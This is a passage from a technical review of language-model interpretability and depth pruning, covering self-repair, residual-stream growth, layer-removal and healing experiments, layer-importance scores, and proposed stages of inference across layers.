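Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads, the units that work side by side within the attention part of a layer. They defined

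self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The main test used Pythia 1B and a million tokens of ordinary text, and further tests used other models. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

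Some of this repair requires no component to take over the lost work. Before the output step, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a suitable model,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

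If the original logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is only 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so normalization alone makes up more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. They also warn that zero ablation, the method behind most layer-deletion results, can greatly change the stream's length.

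The other mechanism they identified is the release of opposition. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly of this kind. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons per model that accounted for over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal from these neurons gradually. A later unit's contribution E to the verdict followed a straight line,

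E(λ) = a + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. A backup that switched on only once the signal was lost would give a bent line. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit was already working against the signal in the intact model. They had picked the units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

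Blocking compensation gives the clearest evidence that it hides components the model uses. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They disabled heads that retrieve the right name and measured the loss in the margin between the two names' logits. In a second run, they also froze the main compensating heads at their normal output. All figures are in logits, and a negative loss means the margin grew.

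| Model size | Margin the disabled heads supplied | Loss of margin | Loss with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Disabling these heads did no harm in the three smaller models, so an experimenter might have concluded that the models didn't use them. But when the models couldn't compensate, they lost most of the margin the heads had supplied. The larger models made up less than half of the loss even when free to compensate. These results cover one narrow task and a small set of heads, so they don't show that larger models also tolerate losing whole layers less well.

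Self-repair is one reason a model can use a layer and still keep the behavior when that layer is deleted. Backups are also easy to miss, because a backup that does little in the intact model looks irrelevant until the component it backs up is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Its method is to remove the main components first and then search for others whose removal has become more harmful. Applying this to layers means testing deletions in combination.

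### A growing residual stream

The last explanation concerns late layers. Most current language models use pre-layer normalization, in which the attention part and the MLP each read a rescaled copy of the residual stream and add their output to the original. The copy has a standard size however large the stream has become, so the outputs don't automatically grow with the stream.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the stream has a length of about √L after L layers, because the squared lengths add up. The second layer's vector is as long as the stream it joins and turns it by about 45 degrees. The fiftieth layer's vector joins a stream of length 7 and turns it by about 8 degrees. To turn the stream as much as the second layer does, the fiftieth would have to add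 a vector seven times as long. Late layers write larger outputs in practice, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages outputs large enough to make up the difference.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, derived the consequence from a layer's derivative, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. For one attention part or MLP f with normalization LN, the derivative is

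I + f′(LN(x)) · LN′(x)

where I is the identity, the derivative of passing the input along unchanged. Normalization divides by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, so LN′(x) shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. As the stream grows, the second term fades and only I is left. Over the whole stack, the size of the derivative is at most the product of

1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²

over all layers l, with A and B constant. If the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, this product levels off at a fixed value, so adding ever more layers can do only a limited amount. If the variance grows linearly, the bound keeps rising. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed activations and weights, and it shows only that growth lies somewhere between linear and exponential. The exponential case is thus the worst case allowed by the theory, and whether a real model comes close to it is a matter for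 measurement.

Sun, Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and tested them on MMLU without fine-tuning. They could remove many of the layers beyond the 18th with minimal loss in performance, and larger models had more such layers. In BERT-Large, which normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition (post-layer normalization), the late layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalization, and found the same contrast. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32. The deeper models ended with a higher variance, and their layers were less effective.

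The proposed fix, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l, so the factor falls from 1 in the first layer to 1/5 in the twenty-fifth. Shrinking the inputs is meant to help late layers by slowing the growth of the residual stream. In the small model, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 with ordinary normalization and about 25 with scaling. Scaling also lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7 in a model with a billion parameters and final loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in one with 7 billion.

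The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that divides the whole stream by the square root of the number of attention parts and MLPs so far. This prevents very large values, but it shrinks old and new contributions alike, so a late layer's share of the stream stays the same. LayerNorm Scaling leaves room for improvement too, since *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models made deeper during training use their depth more, even when LayerNorm Scaling is already in place. *LayerRoPE* (2026) suggests that growth in the stream's length may not be purely a defect, because the length helps to encode how many layers a vector has passed through.

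The stream's growth makes it more plausible that a removable late layer contributed little. A derivative near the identity doesn't prove this, because a layer that adds the same vector to every input has a derivative of exactly I and can still change every prediction. A small addition can also matter. If a stream of length 7 has no component in the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome", adding a vector of length 1 in that direction determines the answer.

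Normalization also affects how many late layers a model can spare. In the 130-million-parameter model, deleting late layers did more damage after training with LayerNorm Scaling than after ordinary training, even though both versions had the same number of layers and were evaluated on the same test. The number of layers one model can spare therefore depends partly on how it was trained, so it is not a property of the task.

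## Removing whole blocks of layers and repairing the damage

The direct way to test how few layers a behavior needs is to remove many at once, since deleting them one at a time can't show this. There are about 10.5 million ways to remove eight layers from a 32-layer model, so researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to remove. Many also train the shortened network briefly before testing it. Both the rule and the training can change how many layers a behavior seems to need.

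### Cutting out one block

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) asked where a language model stores the knowledge it uses to answer questions. They reasoned that if a model still answers correctly without a layer, the weights in that layer aren't necessary for storing the knowledge. They removed one block of consecutive layers from each of seven models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

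If the block starts at layer l and contains n layers, removing it connects layer l + n to the vector that used to enter layer l. That layer now has to work on an unfamiliar input. The mismatch should be small if the block barely turned the residual stream, which Gromov and colleagues measured by the angular distance

d(l, n) = (1/π) · arccos( hₗ · hₗ₊ₙ / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊ₙ‖) )

where hₗ is the vector entering layer l at the last token of a text, the only token whose vector can depend on the whole text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. In the earlier Paris and Rome example, the stream went from (2, 0.2) halfway up to (2, 1.1) at the top. The angle between those vectors is about 23 degrees, so the distance is 0.13.

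For each block size n, they averaged this distance over many texts for every possible starting layer, then removed the block with the smallest average. They expected these blocks to be late in the stack, because a change made early passes through every later layer.

The last step was a short fine-tuning, which they called healing. It ran for 5,000 steps on C4, a large public collection of web text, and used 164 million tokens for the smaller models and 328 million for the larger ones. To save memory, they stored the original weights at low precision, kept them frozen and trained only small matrices added to the MLPs, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Healing added less than 0.02% to the roughly 2 trillion tokens Meta had used to train Llama 2.

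### Where question answering collapsed

As the removed block grew, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The last column converts the fraction removed into the approximate number of layers left in each family's 32-layer model.

| Model family | Layers removed at the collapse | Layers left out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% | 14–18 |
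| Mistral | 35% | 21 |
| Phi-2 | 25% | 24 |
| Qwen | 20% | 26 |

Healing raised the scores modestly and let the models lose slightly more layers before their scores collapsed. The curve had the same shape on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but healing made more difference there. The values in the last column vary widely, even though the exam and procedure are the same. The models also have different intact scores, so the table doesn't show how many layers "MMLU needs".

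Without healing, the models' loss on ordinary web text jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same cut where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, up to 80% of them in Llama 2 70B. A healed model could therefore predict web text nearly as well as before while doing no better than chance on MMLU. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the drop in MMLU accuracy. One plausible reason is that the few hundred million tokens of web text used for healing give a model plenty of practice in general language but contain very little about most of the facts in an exam.

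The angular distances also suggested a simpler rule. In most of the models, the late layers were the most alike, but any block that included the final layer had a distance near the maximum. So Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the final one, without measuring any distances. Scores on question answering soon fell to near chance before healing, but after healing this rule worked almost as well as choosing blocks by distance.

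They took this as strong evidence that healing repairs the damage at the cut and doesn't add knowledge. The result fits that view but doesn't establish it, because two different cuts should also end up with similar scores if both shortened networks learn during fine-tuning to do some of what the removed layers did.

### Late layers or early knowledge

Gromov and colleagues gave two compatible interpretations of their main result. Training may not make proper use of the late layers, or the shallow layers may play the critical role in storing knowledge.

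To find out what the late layers do, the researchers tested Llama 2 70B on other tasks. Scores on GSM8K (math word problems) and HellaSwag (everyday scenes) fell with any amount of pruning. Long answers might have given errors more chances to accumulate, so the researchers also had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. That score stayed flat at first, much as it did when the model answered directly. They concluded that late layers probably matter more for reasoning than for knowledge. The MMLU test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly, and so had much less ability to lose.

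HellaSwag is also an uncertain test of reasoning. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, likewise classed it as reasoning, but found that pruning lowered scores less on their reasoning tests than on open-ended question answering. Those reasoning tests were all multiple-choice, and the scores weren't corrected for guessing, which makes the decline look smaller.

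The idea that late layers are poorly used is consistent with the growth of the residual stream, which weakens their influence. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports it, finding that heads that attend mainly to the marker at the beginning of the text are concentrated in the deeper layers, and that removing one leaves accuracy close to normal. But the late layers do contribute, since removing them hurt performance on GSM8K and the prediction of web text.

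The experiment doesn't show that knowledge sits in shallow layers. MMLU scores held up after many late layers were removed, so those layers weren't necessary for those scores. But they may have contained a second copy of the same facts, and the intact model may have used that copy. The experiment also tested only one way of choosing which layers to remove.

### Scoring each layer by how much it changes

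Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored layers separately instead of looking for a block. Their Block Influence score for layer l is

BIₗ = 1 − average of (hₗ · hₗ₊₁) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊₁‖)

with the average running over all tokens in a sample of text, in their case from books. A layer that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged scores 0. They computed the scores once, in the intact model, and deleted the layers with the lowest ones. They didn't heal the main models afterwards.

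Block Influence and angular distance use the same cosine similarity but can lead to different cuts. Suppose one layer turns the stream by 30 degrees and the next turns it back. Each has a Block Influence of 0.13, but the pair has an angular distance of 0, so Gromov's rule would remove both. Now suppose ten layers each turn the stream by 9 degrees in the same direction. Each has a Block Influence of only 0.01, which would make all ten look nearly useless, but together they turn the stream by a right angle.

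The effect of removing nine of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers depended heavily on the task. Its MMLU score barely changed, going from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its HellaSwag score fell from 71.3% to 53.0%, and its score on XSum, which requires summarizing news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. For Llama 2 13B with ten of its 40 layers removed, Men and colleagues report two MMLU scores, 52.2% in the text and 54.7% in a table, compared with 55.0% for the intact model.

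The final layer is an exception. Deleting it raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 7.6 to 13.4. Almost all of that increase came from the layer's MLP, since deleting only the MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, compared with 7.65 when only the attention part was deleted. One proposed explanation is that this last MLP effectively belongs to the output step.

### Small changes that decide the answer

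Both scores assume that a layer matters little if it changes the stream little. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that this assumption can fail completely. For any set of distinct labeled inputs, one can build a transformer that classifies all of them correctly but gets every one wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer's score can be arbitrarily close to zero.

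A simplified version of their construction has three layers and a stream with three entries. The right answer is "yes", and the model outputs "yes" if the first entry ends up larger than the second.

| Step | Full model | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | – |
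| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first entry to itself and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Layer 2 barely changes the direction of the residual stream because the third entry, which has no effect on the answer, is so large. Layer 2's Block Influence is therefore only 0.00005, while the other two layers score 0.99. But the answer depends on layer 2's small change, which layer 3 amplifies.

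Something similar happens in OLMo, an open 32-layer model. Its layer 16 gets a very low score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the scores with the actual damage for 28 middle layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia on ten datasets. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They also report that cosine similarity put a layer in the wrong rank 93.8% of the time. This is a strict measure, since even a layer ranked one place too high counts as an error, but a random ordering of 28 layers would do only slightly worse, with 96.4% in the wrong rank.

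They instead delete each layer separately and measure how much accuracy on the task itself falls, corrected for guessing. They remove the layer whose deletion does the least harm, measure all the remaining layers again, and repeat. When they removed eight layers from Mistral, measuring again after each deletion raised its score on a set of math problems to 44%, from 22% when they chose all eight layers from a single round of measurements.

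This changed MMLU scores considerably for Llama 3 8B. Neither version in the table below was healed, and the intact model scored 65.1%.

| Layers removed | MMLU, layers chosen by cosine similarity | MMLU, layers chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | 44.1% | 63.0% |
| 16 of 32 | 23.0% | 55.6% |

With half of its layers, the model kept 76% of its margin over guessing. Someone who used only cosine similarity would have concluded that 16 layers can't support the behavior at all. Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers using MMLU's training questions. This suits the definition of depth needed, but it means the 16 layers may be a poor choice for other tasks.

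They also repeated the comparison of tasks. With layers chosen by accuracy, Llama 3 8B still scored over 75% on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and its GSM8K score fell very little after it lost two. Llama 3 8B is much smaller than Llama 2 70B, so this doesn't directly overturn the earlier result, but it shows that an immediate decline can come from removing the wrong layers.

### Layers that matter in combination

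Measuring again after each deletion is still a greedy method, because it never restores a layer it has removed. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this misses the best pair. Deleting layer 27 alone gave the lowest perplexity (14.985), followed by layer 10 (14.992) and layer 11 (15.015). Deleting 27 and 10 together gave 15.454, with or without measuring again after the first deletion. Deleting 10 and 11 together gave 15.428, which is only slightly better, but the example removes only two layers.

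Ding and colleagues treat the layers as players in a cooperative game, in which the payoff u(S) is the model's performance when only the layers in S run. What layer i contributes to a set S is

Δᵢ(S) = u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)

A layer's Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, is the average change in performance from adding that layer to each possible set of other layers, weighted so that every order in which the layers could be added counts equally. A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion sets of layers, far too many to test. One study therefore measured perplexity for 8,000 randomly chosen sets, trained a small network to predict the performance of the others, and used its predictions to estimate each layer's Shapley value. The layers with the lowest estimated values were then removed.

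The predictions explained about 94% of the variation for sets like those in the training sample, but only 25% when most of the test sets were smaller, at 12 to 16 layers. These smaller sets matter most in a search for the minimum depth.

A layer's average contribution also doesn't show whether another layer could replace it. In the earlier example, layers 10 and 14 both supply the capital of France, and either would be enough. If no other layer matters, both have the same Shapley value, one half, even though the best choice is to remove one and keep the other.

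To remove three layers from Llama 2 7B, Ding and colleagues' method chose layers 11, 21 and 23. Block Influence chose 25, 26 and 27, and the two other layer-deletion methods in the comparison also chose none of Ding and colleagues' three. With nine layers removed, Ding and colleagues' model predicted Wikipedia text better than the Block Influence model, with a perplexity of 24.6 compared with 82.0. But it scored only 27.3% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the Block Influence model scored 38.1%.

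In the same comparison, removing six layers by Block Influence left a 26-layer model that scored 25.9% on MMLU. Removing three more, layers 21 to 23, raised the score to 38.1%. A failure after one cut therefore doesn't show that a behavior needs more layers than the cut left.

### Repair changes which layers should go

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, avoided incomplete searches by trying every combination. To make that possible, they paired neighboring layers and removed up to six pairs (up to four in the largest model), which gave about 53,000 shortened versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They tested each version with and without repair by a linear map, which they fitted without gradient training to imitate the missing layers.

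Let c(S) be the rise in loss from removing the groups in S. For two groups i and j, the interaction is

c({i, j}) − c({i}) − c({j})

If removing either group alone does 0.1 of damage and removing both does 0.3, the interaction is 0.1. In each model, removing any one of three to five groups, usually including the first, more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, the interaction was positive for groups close together and faded over a distance of roughly three to six layers. The interaction remained when Su and colleagues replaced the groups with their average output instead of deleting them, so the loss of that average output can't explain it.

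Without repair, spreading the deletions out works better. Whenever Su and colleagues removed four or more groups, the best choice split them into two or three separate runs, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. With the linear repair, the best choice became a single block or a block and one more run, because one map can stand in for a whole run of layers, including the interactions among them.

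Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 13.7 before 12 of its 32 layers were removed.

| How Su and colleagues chose the layers | Perplexity without repair | Perplexity with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all sets without repair | 84.2 | 44.1 |
| Best of all sets with repair | – | 35.1 |
| Block with the smallest cosine distance | – | 94.0 |

Removing the block that changed the residual stream least, then repairing the model, worked less well than removing the best set of layers without repair. Gromov and colleagues' choice to remove a single block looks reasonable because they planned to repair the model afterward, but their way of finding the block could miss better ones.

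These optima are all for predicting Wikipedia text. MMLU accuracy turned out to depend on middle layers that hardly affect Wikipedia prediction. The next table gives MMLU accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B with the linear repair in every case. The intact model scored 68.4%.

| Basis for choosing the layers | 8 of 32 removed | 12 of 32 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 27.0% | 24.0% |
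| Block Influence | 67.1% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy on other MMLU questions | 67.6% | 62.3% |

Here Block Influence did almost as well as choosing the layers by MMLU, despite its weak link to accuracy in other models. It did much worse in Qwen3 14B with 15 of 40 layers removed, where the Block Influence version scored 24.6% and the version chosen by MMLU questions scored 53.3%. A search that optimizes general text prediction can therefore greatly overestimate the depth a specific behavior needs, even when it finds the best possible choice of layers for predicting the text.

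### When healing teaches

Fine-tuning can do more than a fitted linear map, because it adjusts the remaining layers to the task of predicting the training text. Sengupta and colleagues summarize the decline under pruning by a power law,

score = intact score · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

where r is the fraction removed, P₀ is a constant and a larger α means a faster decline. On language tasks, fine-tuning after pruning lowered α from 0.73 to 0.47. Leaving P₀ aside, a model with half its parameters removed would keep about 72% of its score instead of 60%. The law describes how much of the score comes back, but not whether the fine-tuning repaired an old ability or taught a new one.

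Hinostroza and colleagues' healing experiments give better evidence on this. They removed eight layers from Llama 3 8B and then fine-tuned the shortened model on the training questions of each benchmark, for up to ten rounds. They tried removing layers they had chosen and layers picked at random. The intact model in the first column was not fine-tuned this way.

| Test | Intact | Random cut | Random cut, healed | Cut chosen by accuracy, healed |
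|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 82.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% | 89.3% |
| WinoGrande | 73.6% | 44.7% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| ARC Easy | 81.0% | 36.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| MMLU | 65.1% | 25.5% | 34.6% | 61.6% |

On three of the four tests, the healed model with 24 layers beat the intact one with 32. Repairing the mismatch at the cut could at most have restored the original performance, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something about the tasks. Each healed score comes from the best round for that test, chosen using the test questions themselves. This inflates the healed scores a little, but hardly by seven or eight percentage points.

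Removing eight layers at random destroyed the model's BoolQ performance, and healing fully restored it. The healed score therefore shows only what a 24-layer network can learn about the task.

Healing helped much less on MMLU. The model with the random cut still scored close to chance, and the one with the cut chosen by accuracy scored slightly lower after healing than before. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, and its training questions can't supply most of the facts needed for the test. This supports one part of Gromov and colleagues' view, that a short fine-tuning on general text probably didn't teach their models much of the knowledge in MMLU. It could have taught them a lot about predicting web text, the measure that healing improved most.

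Healing with more trainable weights isn't always better. Gromov and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which sets how many new weights the fine-tuning can adjust. In Mistral 7B, a lower rank generally improved MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on web text. They suspect that the higher ranks overfitted to C4. For three of the seven models, they chose a lower rank after comparing MMLU scores, so the healed results partly reflect tuning for MMLU.

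To tell whether healing repaired the model or taught it the behavior, one can give the intact model the same fine-tuning and compare the two, or heal on text unrelated to the behavior. Scores without healing avoid this problem, but they include any damage from the cut itself. The unhealed Llama 3 8B that scored 55.6% on MMLU with 16 layers is stronger evidence about the original model than any of the healed BoolQ scores, because its remaining layers had no further training and anything they could do was already in the intact network.

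## Dividing the layers into stages of inference

To explain why models tolerate losing a middle layer but not the first, Lad and colleagues proposed that the layers work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names into whole units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Works out what each unit means in its context | Word meaning is easiest to read, but the next-token prediction is still vague |
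| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the prediction narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Settles the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress tokens take over, and the MLPs write larger outputs |

A tokenizer may split the last word of "She could no longer hide her unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then uses the vector at "appiness" to predict the next token. In the four-stage account, the early layers add information from "un" and "h" to that vector, so that it represents the whole word. The next layers add that unhappiness is an emotion and that she has been hiding it. Later layers raise the probability of tokens that could follow, such as a period, "at" or "with", and the last few layers set their final probabilities.

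### Joining the pieces of a word

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term "detokenization" to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues. They found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their model received as the tokens "Libert" and "arian".

Lad and colleagues' evidence for this stage comes from attention. In GPT-2, Phi and Pythia models, early layers directed much of their attention to the few tokens just before the current one, and later layers directed less of it there. The researchers also compared 16-token texts that ended in a four-token word, such as "shenanigans", with texts that didn't. In one early attention head of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of the word attended most strongly to the word's first token. This pattern didn't appear in the other texts.

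Attention patterns show where information could come from, but not whether the model combines a word's pieces into a whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words*. They took the vector at a word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word twice. If the model writes "unhappiness", the vector at "appiness" must have contained the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, this worked for 64% of multi-token words with vectors from layers 5 to 7. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

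Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified the parts of the network that join the pieces of a word. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, then compared the vector at the last piece with the one the model computes for the intact word. Near the last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". When the joining fails, the model's predictions can be wrong for the word. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after "advanced", including "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

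They then paired successful splits with failed ones and copied the outputs of single components from the successful run into the failed one. When the two words differed in their first piece, copying the second layer's attention output moved the failed run 53% of the way toward the successful word. The effect was about an eighth as large for ordinary phrases such as "the cat". When the words differed in their second piece, copying attention output had almost no effect, but copying the second layer's MLP output again moved the failed run 53% of the way. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

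This also measures how many layers the model needs to join a word's pieces. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. Words in two pieces needed three of Llama 2's 32 layers, those in three pieces needed about six, and those in six pieces needed seven. The number of layers rises slowly after three pieces because the pieces in between pass information along in parallel.

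Kaplan and colleagues also artificially split single-token words into pieces and used a version of the logit lens to look for the original word. In the same model, the lens found the word reliably only from about layer 8 and worked best around layer 15. The last piece therefore held the information needed to rebuild the word several layers before the lens could detect it. Relying on the lens alone would have placed the end of detokenization too late.

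### Meaning without a prediction

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues looked for information about meaning in each layer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's vectors, to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" means different things in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In five models, one from each family, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle, and then fell.

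Peak accuracy is modest, below 65% in these models compared with 50% for guessing. A probe shows where a linear classifier can most easily read information, which may not be where the model produces or uses it.

The other half of the evidence is that the middle layers don't yet give a confident next-token prediction. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and measured the entropy of the resulting prediction,

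H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. In the earlier Paris and Rome example, entropy falls from 0.97 bits halfway up to 0.47 bits at the top. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the maximum is 15.6 bits. In the models Lad and colleagues tested, entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and then fell steadily. The KL divergence from the final prediction also began to fall steadily around the middle.

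On this reading, a middle layer may already represent "unhappiness" as a hidden emotion while the logit lens still shows no next token as clearly the most likely. The lens can miss information that a layer holds in another form, as it did with "plasma" in GPT-2. High entropy at a middle layer therefore shows only that the output step can't extract a prediction there, and the model may still have made progress toward one.

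### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

The evidence for the last two stages comes from single neurons in the MLPs. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. Multiplying w by the output vector of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit:

effects on the logits = W · w

where the rows of W are the tokens' output vectors.

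Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by the shape of this list. Skew shows whether the extreme values are mostly positive or mostly negative. Kurtosis shows how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. Here are three hypothetical neurons in a model with 1,000 tokens:

| Neuron | Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
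|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers the other 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One prediction neuron in a medium-sized GPT-2 model raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which are probably years. A suppression neuron in the same model lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five copies of this model they examined, each trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about halfway through the layers, then suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Lad and colleagues found the same order in their 16 models.

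Many of these neurons affect the same group of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they work as an ensemble, each making a partly independent estimate of whether, say, a year comes next. If four such estimates have independent errors of equal size, averaging them halves the error. Losing one estimate would then increase the error of the average by only about 15%, which fits the finding that deleting a layer in this part of the stack does little harm.

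The purpose of the suppression neurons is less clear. Lad and colleagues propose that they remove obsolete features that only add noise. But Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active before "1970". This suggests that they suppress plausible candidates to keep the model from becoming overconfident, rather than clearing away irrelevant ones.

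Lad and colleagues tested sharpening more directly by running five neighboring layers twice each. Repeating layers in the second half of the stack lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating earlier ones did. Models with repeats at 80% to 90% of their depth also did better on benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to clearer predictions. But making the top-ranked token more likely can't correct a wrong one, so the repeated layers probably do more than sharpen.

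### Early guesses and later refinement

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) offer a different account of the same progression. They propose that a model first makes a guess based on how common tokens are, then refines it as information from the context accumulates. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens.

One experiment gave models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and sorted each layer's top prediction by how common the token is. The ten most common tokens, such as "the", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer and about 33% at the last. The final prediction differed from the first layer's about 80% of the time when the first layer predicted one of these ten tokens, and nearly always when it predicted a rare one.

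These guesses may come from the lens's trained translators rather than from the model. Training adjusts each translator to minimize the average KL divergence between the final predictions P and its own output Q. If a layer's vector contained no useful information, the best Q would be the average of all the final predictions, whose top token is always a common one. The translator would then produce a frequency-based guess even if the model had made none. When Gupta and colleagues read the early layers with the logit lens instead, rare tokens dominated. They attributed this to the logit lens's known failures in early layers.

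To check for such a bias, they retrained the translators for Pythia 6.9B with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. The word was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, so the translator probably hadn't just learned how often it occurs. This supports their view that the early vectors themselves favor common tokens. The result doesn't show that later layers use the early guess, which the word "refine" implies.

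According to the tuned lens, the models answer a multiple-choice question by moving the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, to the top ranks in the first half of the layers and choosing among them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while a model was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one.

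So the set of possible answers becomes fixed partway through the layers. The test shows less about the second half, which Gupta and colleagues describe as reasoning among the options, because they counted only which set the answer came from. The layers after that point might just have been turning an existing choice into a token.

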